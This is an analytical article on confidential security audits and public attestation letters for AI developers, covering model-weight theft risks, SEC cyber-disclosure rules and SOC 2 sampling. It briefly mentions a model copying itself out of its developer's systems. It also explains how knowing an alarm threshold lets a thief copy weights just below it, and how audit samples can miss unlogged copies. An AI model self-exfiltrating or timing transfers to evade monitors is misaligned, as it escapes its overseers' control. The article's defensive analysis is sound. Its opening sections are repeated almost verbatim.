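# Confidential Security Audits of AI Developers with Public Attestation Letters

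## What is a confidential audit with a public letter, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A confidential security audit with a public letter is a way to check a company's defences without exposing them. The company gives an independent auditor access to its systems and records. The auditor promises secrecy, tests the defences and writes a full report that stays private. Outsiders receive a short public letter with the auditor's conclusion. Banks and cloud providers already buy private security reviews of roughly this kind, and researchers now propose them for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Such a company most needs to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

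Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 under their voluntary accord with the White House. The auditor's stated job is to monitor "model safety", so it is unclear how closely anyone will examine the security of model weights. It is also unclear what the public will get to read.

### What there is to steal, and who wants to know

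*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), explained why a thief would prefer a model's weights to a developer's other assets. Stealing them avoids the cost of data, research and training, and training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only the weights, the architecture (the model's structural plan, which is harder to keep secret than the weights) and enough computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people running a stolen model would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push a developer to be careful.

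RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels to match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes the levels. A level 1 system can probably stop amateurs, and a level 2 system can probably stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND also lists 38 ways attackers could get in, from unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, developers should also guard against a model that copies itself to outside systems, according to *Regulating AI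 Agents* (2026).

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of model weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, but these were leaks rather than break-ins. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

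Several groups outside an AI company have a stake in how secure it is. Customers send it sensitive data and want to know who else might read it. Governments worry that one successful theft by a foreign state could erase what *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls "potentially years of technological advantage". The public would bear the consequences if a thief misused a stolen model. Rival developers have a stake too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that some companies set their own level of acceptable risk by looking at what competitors have released, so evidence that a competitor keeps to its safeguards could ease the pressure to rush. Even inside the company, directors and most employees can see little of its defences directly.

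### The dilemma

Picture two developers. One wants to be believed, so it publishes everything: a diagram of its network, the machines that hold the weights, the rules by which its monitoring software decides that a download looks suspicious. An outside expert can now form a view of the defences. So can a thief, who learns which machine to aim at and how slowly to copy in order to stay below the alarm. (How much a capable thief really gains from this is a separate matter.)

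The other developer publishes a single sentence, "We take security seriously." The thief learns nothing from it, but neither does the customer or the regulator, because any company could write it, however good or bad its defences.

Real statements mostly fall between these two, and closer to the vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise of controls that will make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and eventually for states. The developer promises to introduce them "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have become proficient in certain dangerous areas. The assessment understandably gave this framework zero for measurable thresholds on containing its models, since a reader cannot tell how difficult "extremely difficult" is, or whether any of the controls exist yet. Other developers have made no public security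 commitments. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most leading companies had about finished level 2 on RAND's scale and were moving into level 3, with perhaps some advanced ones starting on level 4. The specialist had to guess because the companies' actual levels were "not publicly stated anywhere".

RAND accepts that developers hold information they cannot responsibly share, but it also insists that outsiders need a common understanding of how security measures produce actual security. Both points seem right to me, so more openness alone does not solve the problem.

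## What is a confidential audit with a public letter, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A confidential security audit with a public letter checks a company's defences without exposing them. The company opens its systems and records to an independent auditor, who promises secrecy. The auditor tests the defences and records the findings in a full, private report, while outsiders receive a short letter with the auditor's conclusion. Banks and cloud providers already use private security reviews of roughly this kind, and researchers now propose them for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies most need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

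Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 under their voluntary accord with the White House. The auditor's stated job is to monitor "model safety", so it is unclear how closely anyone will examine the security of model weights, or what the public will get to read.

### What there is to steal, and who wants to know

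*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights first. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights also embody the data and the research. To run the model, a thief with the weights needs only its architecture (its structural plan, which is harder to keep secret) and enough computing power. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people running a stolen model would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push a developer to be careful.

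RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels to match. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can probably stop most professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to withstand crime syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND also listed 38 ways to attack, from unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's code of practice also expects developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to guard against a model copying itself out of their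 systems.

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, but these were leaks rather than break-ins. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

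Customers send AI developers sensitive data and want to know who else might read it. Governments worry that a foreign state could, in the words of *AI Security Priorities* (2026), erase "potentially years of technological advantage" with a successful theft. The public would face the consequences of whatever a thief did with a model that had no safeguards. Rival developers also have a stake. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that some companies define acceptable risk by reference to what competitors have released, so evidence that a competitor keeps its safeguards could ease the pressure to rush. Even a company's own directors and most of its employees have a limited view of its defences.

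### The dilemma

Picture two developers. One wants outsiders to believe it, so it publishes everything: a diagram of its network, the machines that hold the weights, the rules by which its monitoring software decides that a download looks suspicious. An outside expert can now form a view of the defences. So can a thief, who learns which machine to aim at and how slowly to copy in order to stay below the alarm. (How much a capable thief really gains from this is a separate matter.)

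The other developer publishes only the sentence "We take security seriously." A company with excellent defences and a company with none could both have written that, so the thief, the customer and the regulator all learn nothing from it.

Some real statements are not much more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise of controls that will make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and eventually for states. The developer says it will add them "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have become proficient in certain dangerous areas. A reader cannot tell how difficult "extremely difficult" is, or whether any of the controls exist yet, and the assessment gave this framework zero for quantitative thresholds on containing its models. Other developers have made no public security commitments at all. In *Security*, a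 talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist had to estimate where the leading companies fall on RAND's scale because, the speaker noted, their actual levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". The specialist estimated that most had about finished level 2 and were moving into level 3, with perhaps a few advanced ones starting on level 4.

RAND accepts that developers hold information they cannot responsibly share, but it also insists that outsiders need a common understanding of how security measures turn into actual security. Both needs can be met only if someone other than the developer can examine the secret material and report back. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and that companies that assess themselves have a poor record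 in other industries. There is also a commercial reason to doubt developers' own assurances. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, argue that a developer in a race may see security as a cost that slows it down, and may spend less on it if it thinks its rivals are doing the same.

### How the arrangement works

For example, a developer might begin by claiming that nobody can copy the weights of its largest model without a second employee's approval.

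The developer and auditor then agree on the criteria, the written standard the auditor will use to judge the claim. Here the standard might require a recorded approval for every copy from someone other than the requester. Frontier developers have no single agreed standard. Mitch and colleagues found that the published security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of sources, including a US government catalogue of security controls, RAND's report and SOC 2, the accounting profession's scheme for examining service companies.

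The two sides also set the audit's scope, meaning the systems, sites, period and threats it covers. In the example, the audit covers two data centres from January to June, and the threats are outside criminals and a single dishonest employee. It excludes a contractor's backup site and foreign intelligence services. A reader who skips the scope can easily believe that the auditor checked more than it did. The period matters as much as the sites, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks as its systems change.

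Next the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and gets access. This creates a risk, because the auditor's notes amount to a guide to the company's weak points. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020, though the figure is not specific to auditors. They suggest that companies borrow safeguards from other sensitive industries by vetting the auditor's staff, logging every file they open, keeping the most sensitive information in a reading room and escorting visitors. Brundage and colleagues would show certain material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

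The auditor then tests the approval rule by picking forty entries from the log of copy requests and checking each for a second approval. An assistant tries to copy a harmless test file from a single account and fails, as intended. The auditor also asks engineers what they do when the approver is on holiday. Two of the forty requests have no second approval. Each is an exception, meaning a test in which the control (the approval rule) did not work as described.

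The auditor writes all of this into the full report, including the machines involved and the two failures. Brundage and colleagues want the company to be able to correct factual errors at this stage but have no say over the conclusions. They would send the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator. Homewood and colleagues add that employees could read a lightly redacted copy under a confidentiality agreement. Companies that buy SOC 2 examinations commonly show the report to customers on similar terms. Everyone else gets the public letter, which identifies the auditor, the criteria, the scope and the conclusion but omits the machines.

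The developer can choose whether to publish, at least when no law requires the audit. Homewood and colleagues list options that range from complete silence to a detailed public report. At a minimum, they suggest that the company acknowledge that a review took place, though outsiders would learn nothing about the result from this. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

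The developer normally pays for the audit, so the auditor's income depends on the company it is examining. Fees tend to rise with the hours worked, which makes a thorough audit cost more than a quick one. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models.

### What the auditor can conclude

Auditors offer two usual degrees of confidence. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute: the auditor has tested enough to state a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the control operated effectively from January to June." Limited assurance rests on less testing, often mainly on questions to staff and a reading of documents, and the conclusion comes in a negative form, that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the control had failed. In the example, an auditor who tested forty requests might give reasonable assurance. One who read the policy and interviewed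 the head of security could at most give limited assurance. To a hurried reader the two letters look much alike. (Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-step scale for AI audits, and concede that the top two steps are not yet feasible.)

The conclusion itself takes one of four forms:

- A clean opinion has no reservations. It can coexist with exceptions. If the two missing approvals were isolated slips and another control caught both copies, the auditor may well decide that the criteria were met overall.
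- A qualified opinion is favourable apart from a stated reservation, for instance that the approval rule worked everywhere except on one storage cluster.
- In an adverse opinion the auditor concludes that the developer did not meet the criteria. Perhaps engineers routinely approved their own requests.
- A disclaimer is a refusal to give an opinion, because the auditor could not get enough evidence. Had the developer deleted its logs for March and April, this might be the result.

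People use "security audit" for several services, not all of which end in an opinion of this kind. An attestation does, because the auditor examines a claim or a set of controls against criteria and signs a conclusion about it. A certification body confirms that a company's way of managing security meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, for which Anthropic holds a certificate. The public result is closer to a pass mark than to a reasoned opinion. In a penetration test, the company hires specialists to try to break in, usually for an agreed number of days, and report the weaknesses they find. If they fail to get in, the company has learned only that these people could not do so in that time by the methods it allowed. An auditor can use a penetration test as evidence, but the test alone does not show whether the approval rule worked from January to June.

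### Three questions behind "are the weights safe?"

Even a clean opinion with reasonable assurance may answer a question that the reader did not ask.

One question is whether the published claim is true. In the example, the auditor checks whether a second employee approves each copy, and the forty requests largely settle that question.

Another is whether the developer followed its own policy. Internal rules usually go well beyond public statements. They may require a quarterly review of who has access, for example, or an alarm for large transfers at night. Homewood and colleagues call this check a compliance review and reserve the word "audit" for more formal exercises. It suits AI companies because many have written policies to check; twelve had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Its weakness is that the company writes the rules, so it could pass by following an undemanding policy.

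The remaining question is whether the protection is good enough, which Homewood and colleagues treat as a separate exercise, an adequacy review. The answer depends on the attacker. The two-person rule stops a single dishonest engineer, but not an intelligence service that steals both employees' passwords. Adequacy is also much harder to judge than whether a control exists. RAND's experts broadly agreed about what less capable attackers can do, but disagreed far more about the most capable ones. An auditor can check the log to confirm that forty approvals exist, but declaring the weights safe from a determined state would mean taking a side where specialists disagree.

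Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and to measure their practices against their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Homewood and colleagues confine their proposal to compliance. A letter based on their narrower model could be accurate even if a foreign state could steal the developer's weights.

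## Does publishing security details help attackers?

How much a public letter can safely disclose depends on what a thief could do with the information. It would barely help a thief to know that a company's board discusses security every quarter, but it would help a lot to know the exact size of data transfer that sets off an alarm. Most of what a developer knows about its own defences falls between these two in usefulness to a thief.

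### Sorting the information

The developer in the earlier example requires a second employee to approve every copy of its largest model. The developer's knowledge of its defences falls into roughly five kinds.

| Kind of information | Example for model weights | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance facts | The head of security reports to the board every quarter on who can reach the weights | Very little, beyond learning whom to impersonate |
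| Classes of control | Every copy of the weights needs a second employee's approval | Give up on bribing a single engineer |
| Named products and configurations | The approvals run on a certain vendor's software, in a certain version | Look up its known flaws, buy the same software and rehearse |
| Unfixed weaknesses | A contractor's backup site still uses a shared password, and the fix is due in March | Break in there before March |
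| Detection thresholds | An alarm goes off when one account copies more than 10 gigabytes in an hour | Copy 9 gigabytes an hour |

Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. A thief who knows the alarm threshold can copy nine gigabytes an hour and finish in a little over nine days. Without that knowledge, the thief has to guess a safe speed. Guessing too high sets off the alarm within the first hour, while a cautious guess of one gigabyte an hour means 83 days of copying, during which somebody may notice the stolen account.

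Other numbers are much safer to publish. If the developer's network cannot send out more than one gigabyte an hour in total, the theft takes 83 days whether or not the thief has read about the limit. An outside expert, on the other hand, would learn a good deal from that figure. (Setting the limit so low is hard in practice, because the same network may have to carry the model's answers to customers.)

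Publishing a security weakness is dangerous only until it is fixed. Once a contractor has replaced a shared password, for example, the developer could disclose the problem at little risk, and readers would learn how long the repair took.

The risk of publishing classes of control is harder to judge. RAND and others have already described the controls that a careful developer should have, so a thief gains little from learning that a company has them. Learning that a company lacks one is more useful to a thief, who can sometimes infer this from a gap in a published list. Facts that are harmless on their own can also help an attacker when combined. For example, someone who knows the names of a company's security chief and one of its software vendors can write a convincing fake email from the vendor.

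### When secrecy protects

The limit on outgoing traffic fits a rule from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Soldiers can replace a key quickly, but a whole cipher system is hard to keep secret and slow to replace. The rule is for designers and doesn't oblige anyone to publish. It also allows some secrets, such as an alarm threshold, which is rather like a key because the developer can change it in an afternoon and has good reason to hide it.

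Computer specialists often say there is "no security through obscurity", while the military says "loose lips sink ships". *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) announced an article that tried to work out when each one holds. Peter Swire is a law professor and was the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy. His model is only "semi-mathematical", as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) put it, because he ranks each factor as high or low and assigns no numbers.

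Swire assumes that disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, but to different degrees. If attackers gain little and defenders gain a lot, it makes sense to publish. Open-source programmers assume this is the case when they invite strangers to look for mistakes in their code. If attackers gain a lot and defenders gain little, as with the route of a troop ship, it makes sense to keep the information secret. If both gain a lot, it makes sense to share the information within a limited group, as banks do when they warn each other about a current fraud. If neither gains much, the choice hardly matters.

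How much publication helps attackers depends on how much protection secrecy provided. To assess this, Swire considers how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attempts. A hidden defence works best against the first attacker, and many attempts that take little effort will reveal it.

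The case for publishing security details is clearest for widely used software. A hacker can buy a copy of an operating system and attack it repeatedly without anyone noticing, so the maker's secrets don't last long. Millions of other users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves, and some of them can help repair it.

A weight store differs from an operating system on nearly every point. A thief cannot buy a copy to practise on, and each attempt against the real one risks discovery. No other customers run the same store and need warning, and few outsiders know enough about it to suggest improvements. So under Swire's model, the details of a weight store are more like those of the troop ship than those of the operating system.

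Two things complicate this. First, a weight store consists largely of ordinary products, such as cloud servers, login services and operating systems, and a thief can practise on those. Second, a computer intrusion may go unnoticed. When Swire posted his paper to a security mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity replied angrily and rejected the claim that computer and physical security have no necessary difference. He argued that people know whether someone stole their chair today, but may not know whether someone hacked them.

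Aitel's point matters a lot for weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. RAND's finding that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years supports this. An intruder who has spent a year inside the network has probably read the configuration files and alarm settings, and gains nothing from a published description of them. Secrecy about such details may therefore help most against moderately capable attackers and least against the best state hackers, though it could still hinder those hackers before they get in.

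Developers can publish some security details without publishing all of them. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that the debate treated disclosure as if it had to cover every detail, which its supporters had never recommended. Companies may also have reasons for silence other than security. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up article separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one, such as guarding a trade secret. A developer that refuses to describe its storage system might be worried about thieves, rivals, or looking careless. An outsider cannot tell which, but an auditor who has seen the system has a much better chance of doing so.

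### A compromise written by a financial regulator

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to decide how much security detail companies listed on American exchanges should disclose. Its staff issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011, and the agency issued more in 2018. Companies still differed in how specifically they described incidents, and some buried their security risks among unrelated ones.

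In March 2022 the SEC proposed a stricter rule, which it describes in its final rule (SEC 2023). Within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident was material, a company would have had to report when it discovered the incident, whether the incident was still going on, its nature and scope, whether anyone had stolen, altered or accessed data, how it affected operations, and whether the company had fixed the problem. Under settled law, information is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important.

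The proposal drew more than 150 comment letters. Some commenters warned that reporting an attack while it was under way would alert the intruder, who would then be harder to remove. Others expected news of a weakness to attract new attackers, who might go after every company with the same supplier. Several objected to the question about repairs, and some called the whole proposal a road map for attackers. One argued that companies would stop sharing warnings with each other for fear that someone would later use those warnings against them. Other commenters wanted more detail, including standardised severity ratings and an account of how each company had discovered the attack.

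The final rule cut the three most sensitive items: whether the incident was still going on, whether it had compromised data, and the state of the repairs. Form 8-K is the form companies use to report important events between regular reports, and under its new Item 1.05 they must describe the material aspects of an incident's nature, scope and timing, along with its material impact or likely impact. An instruction adds that a company need not give specific or technical information about its response or its systems "in such detail as would impede" the response or the repair. In the terms of the table above, this protects configurations and unfixed weaknesses. (Some AI laws let developers redact published documents for similar reasons.)

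The agency would not let companies withhold news of an incident just because it was ongoing. It accepted that disclosure could still alert the attacker, but judged that investors' need for timely information outweighed that risk. It also pointed out that delayed reports can help attackers, who can trade on what they know while share prices don't yet reflect the incident.

A company can postpone a report in two cases. If it falls under the Federal Communications Commission's rule on breaches of customer network information, it may wait up to seven business days after notifying the Secret Service and the FBI, provided it tells the SEC in writing. Any company may also delay for security reasons, but only if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. This delay can last up to 30 days, with an extension of up to 30 more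 and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, a final 60. Any delay beyond those 120 days would require an exemption from the SEC. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*, objected that the Attorney General would probably use this power only in exceptional cases, so companies would still have to reveal incidents they had not yet contained.

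Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for non-financial disclosure, requires a company to describe in its annual report its processes, "if any", for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks. The company must also explain how the board oversees those risks and what role management plays. The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. The remaining disclosures are mostly governance facts and broad classes of control. Item 106 does not require an independent auditor to check them.

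Suppose a listed developer discovers on a Monday that an intruder has copied part of its best model's weights, and concludes on Thursday that investors would care. It has to file with the SEC by the following Wednesday. It can't wait until its investigation ends to decide whether the theft is material, because the SEC expects a company to judge from incomplete facts when an incident affects what the company considers its "crown jewels". In the filing, the developer might say that an intruder copied part of an unreleased model in June and describe the sales it expects to lose. It need not name the storage software or the flaw.

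The materiality test, however, concerns investors. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it quietly, the developer might lose very little money, even if the theft worried a government. The developer could perhaps conclude in good faith that the theft was not material. This is less likely because the SEC also counts reputational harm and lost competitiveness. But the SEC states that Item 1.05 serves investors, not other agencies or the people affected.

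A law Congress passed in 2022 will require companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report serious incidents separately to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours. The reports will stay confidential, except in anonymised form. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule implementing the law was under interagency review as of 1 October 2026 and was expected to take effect in early 2027. Together, the public and private regimes would somewhat resemble an audit's public letter and full report, except that the company writes both and no auditor compares them.

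### What has become of the rules

The SEC's commissioners adopted the rules by three votes to two, as Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023) reported, and the agency's current leadership wants fewer disclosure requirements in general. In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal both Item 106 and Item 1.05. In their letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they argue that the descriptions required by Item 106 help attackers, for example by identifying the officers whom a fraudster might impersonate. They also argue that companies' descriptions have grown so similar that investors learn nothing from them, which is in some tension with the first complaint.

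A list of job titles might be of little use to an investor but useful to someone writing fake emails. But if hundreds of companies publish nearly the same paragraph, it can't help an attacker much in choosing among them. The letter's case against Item 106 rests on what attackers could do, and it cites no attack that began with a filing. Its complaint about sameness is more worrying for anyone designing a public attestation letter. SIFMA suspects that companies copy their peers' descriptions and may even adopt processes to fit the rule, which suggests that a safe disclosure format can drift towards boilerplate.

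Commissioner Mark Uyeda has also named Item 106 as a candidate for simplification, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. In November 2026, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* described what looked like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, but the proposals it discusses concern other subjects, such as executive pay, twice-yearly reporting and shareholder votes. The cybersecurity rules therefore appear to still be in force in late 2026, though there is a real chance they will change.

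Enforcement has weakened too. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Russian government hackers had planted malware in the company's Orion software, which spread it to customers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the SEC accused the company and Brown of knowing about specific security shortcomings and never telling investors. The events predated the 2023 rules, so the SEC relied mainly on older anti-fraud law.

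In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case. According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), only a narrow set of fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures survived. Those claims centred on a security statement that SolarWinds had posted on its website. In November 2025 the SEC dropped them and cannot bring them again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC explained the decision only as an "exercise of its discretion". The courts never decided whether the statement was fraudulent. Developers that post reassuring security pages still face some legal risk, since the judge let that part of the case proceed, but they have less reason to expect the SEC to pursue them.

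Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed companies, so they already file under these rules. Their descriptions cover the whole business, and a reader cannot expect them to treat model weights separately. Privately held developers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have long been, have no such duty until they offer shares to the public. A&O Shearman reports a proposal that would give every newly listed company at least five years before the SEC's fullest disclosure requirements apply, though it's unclear whether it would postpone the cybersecurity items.

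### Do attackers make use of disclosures?

Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, tested whether companies that mention trade secrets in their annual reports later suffer more breaches. According to a summary from the American Accounting Association, the study covered about 7,500 companies over nine years, and about a third of the annual reports mentioned trade secrets. Mentioning them was associated with a roughly 30% higher chance of a breach, even though companies normally withheld the secrets themselves. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a company with a 3% chance of a breach in a given year would instead have about a 4% chance.

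The researchers found a stronger link among younger companies, companies with fewer employees, and those in less concentrated industries. This makes some sense, since hackers already know that a famous company has something worth stealing but may need a hint that an obscure one does too.

Companies with valuable secrets attract thieves anyway, so simply comparing companies that mention secrets with those that don't would prove little. Ettredge and colleagues used several methods to address this. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any trait that stays constant. They matched companies that mentioned secrets with similar ones that did not. They also used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect whether a company mentions its secrets but have no other connection with breaches. The link between mentioning secrets and being breached held under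 all of these methods.

The link between mentioning trade secrets and being breached still might not be causal. A company may start mentioning trade secrets in the year it acquires them, so thieves could be responding to the secrets rather than the report. Matching adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure, and an instrumental variable works only if the assumption behind it holds. Breach data also include only intrusions that somebody discovered and disclosed, and the SEC's release cites evidence that companies underreport incidents. A company careful enough to list its trade secrets might also be better at detecting intrusions, so it could record more breaches without being attacked more often.

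Diepenbrock (2018), in *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds*, quotes Ettredge as saying that more disclosure pleases investors but also helps attackers, and that managers should weigh one against the other. The study's result has limited relevance for a frontier developer. Hackers learn from the mention of a trade secret that there is something to steal, but everyone already knows that OpenAI and Google have model weights. Whether describing security measures makes an attack easier is still an open question, which the study did not examine.

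The SEC's 2023 rules are hard to use as a test of whether disclosure helps attackers, because they made thousands of listed companies describe their security at about the same time. That leaves few comparable companies that did not disclose, and private firms differ from listed ones in many other ways. Researchers could instead compare detailed descriptions with vague ones, but they will find little difference to work with if SIFMA is right that the descriptions have converged. Every company that files a report under Item 1.05 has already had a serious incident. To learn whether filing attracts a second attack, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar victims that did not disclose, which are the hardest to find. No theft of frontier model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, so there are not yet any cases to count.

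## What does a SOC 2 examination test, and what does its public SOC 3 version leave out?

Accountants already divide the results of a security audit into a confidential report and a public one. A company shows its full SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report to customers who agree to keep it confidential. The SOC 3 report is a short version of the same examination that anyone can read. The AICPA, the professional body of American certified public accountants, writes the rules for both, and only an accounting firm can sign the reports.

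SOC 2 grew out of an older scheme that companies had misused. *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* traces it to SAS 70, which the AICPA issued in 1992 for auditors of suppliers whose work affected their customers' accounts, such as payroll firms. Companies began to advertise SAS 70 reports as proof of good security, even though the scheme set no security criteria and each company chose which controls its auditor examined. From 2010 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with SOC 1 for controls that affect customers' accounts, SOC 2 for security and related matters, and SOC 3 for the public. Under SOC 2, companies have to meet fixed criteria and put their claims in writing, but they still decide which systems the audit covers and which auditor to hire.

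### From the company's claim to the auditor's opinion

Suppose a bank wants to use the model of the developer in the earlier example and asks for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract.

The developer first writes a system description, which covers the service it sells, the servers and software behind it, the staff who run it, the data they handle and the procedures they follow. The description also lists the developer's main promises to customers, such as keeping the bank's prompts confidential. Executives then sign an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were good enough to keep those promises. The AICPA has separate criteria for the description, and *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported in November that the AICPA was consulting on a new version.

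The auditor judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is mandatory. The security consultancy Tevora explains that companies add the others depending on their services, commitments and customers' needs. A developer could therefore leave out confidentiality and still truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report.

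The criteria describe results and leave the method to the company. One security criterion, for instance, requires a company to restrict access to the information it has to protect. Our developer does this by requiring a second employee to approve every copy of the weights, while another might rely on passwords and a quarterly review of who has them. Under each criterion, the AICPA also lists "points of focus", or details to consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every one. The company and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion, so two companies with clean opinions can have defences of very different strength.

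In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls exist on a single date and would meet the criteria if they worked as designed. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If the developer introduced its approval rule on 29 June, it could get a clean Type 1 report dated 30 June, when engineers had barely used the rule, so the bank should ask for a Type 2 report.

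At the end, the auditor gives an opinion, with reasonable assurance, on whether the controls were good enough, judged by the criteria, for the developer to keep its commitments to customers. The developer can show the report to the bank, other customers, business partners and regulators, but the AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to people who know enough about the service to understand them.

State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) uses the SOC 2 process to criticise how OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model a critical cyber risk. OpenAI did not literally issue a SOC 2 report on itself, but it wrote the risk framework, set the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result. In a SOC 2 examination, outsiders write the criteria and do the testing. The article is right about this difference but goes too far in claiming that the accounting firm has no stake in the result, since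 the firm usually wants the client to hire it again the next year.

### How a control can fail while the opinion stays clean

Auditors rarely check every use of a control. In the earlier example, the auditor picked forty copy requests from six months of records. If 7% of all requests lacked a second approval, a random sample of forty would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05). So even if all forty requests had passed, the auditor could only have been 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of all requests lacked a second approval. With two failures in forty, the upper limit at the same confidence level is about 15%.

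Samples of this size are reasonable for finding out whether staff usually follow a rule, but poor at finding a single theft. Suppose engineers made 1,000 copy requests in the six months and one of them was a theft without a second approval. The chance that the forty sampled requests include it is 4%. If the thief copied the weights without making a request, the chance is zero, because the auditor drew the sample from the log of requests. To find such a copy, the auditor would have to compare the log with the storage system's record of who read the files.

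In the example, the auditor found two requests without a second approval. The SOC 2 report must show this exception beside the approval rule, along with the number of requests tested. The auditor then considers whether the developer restricted access well enough anyway. Suppose both requests were made in a week when the usual approver was on holiday, and the storage system blocks copies to machines outside the two data centres. The auditor tests the block, finds that it worked throughout the period, and confirms that both copies went to approved servers. The auditor can then reasonably conclude that the developer met the criterion and give a clean opinion.

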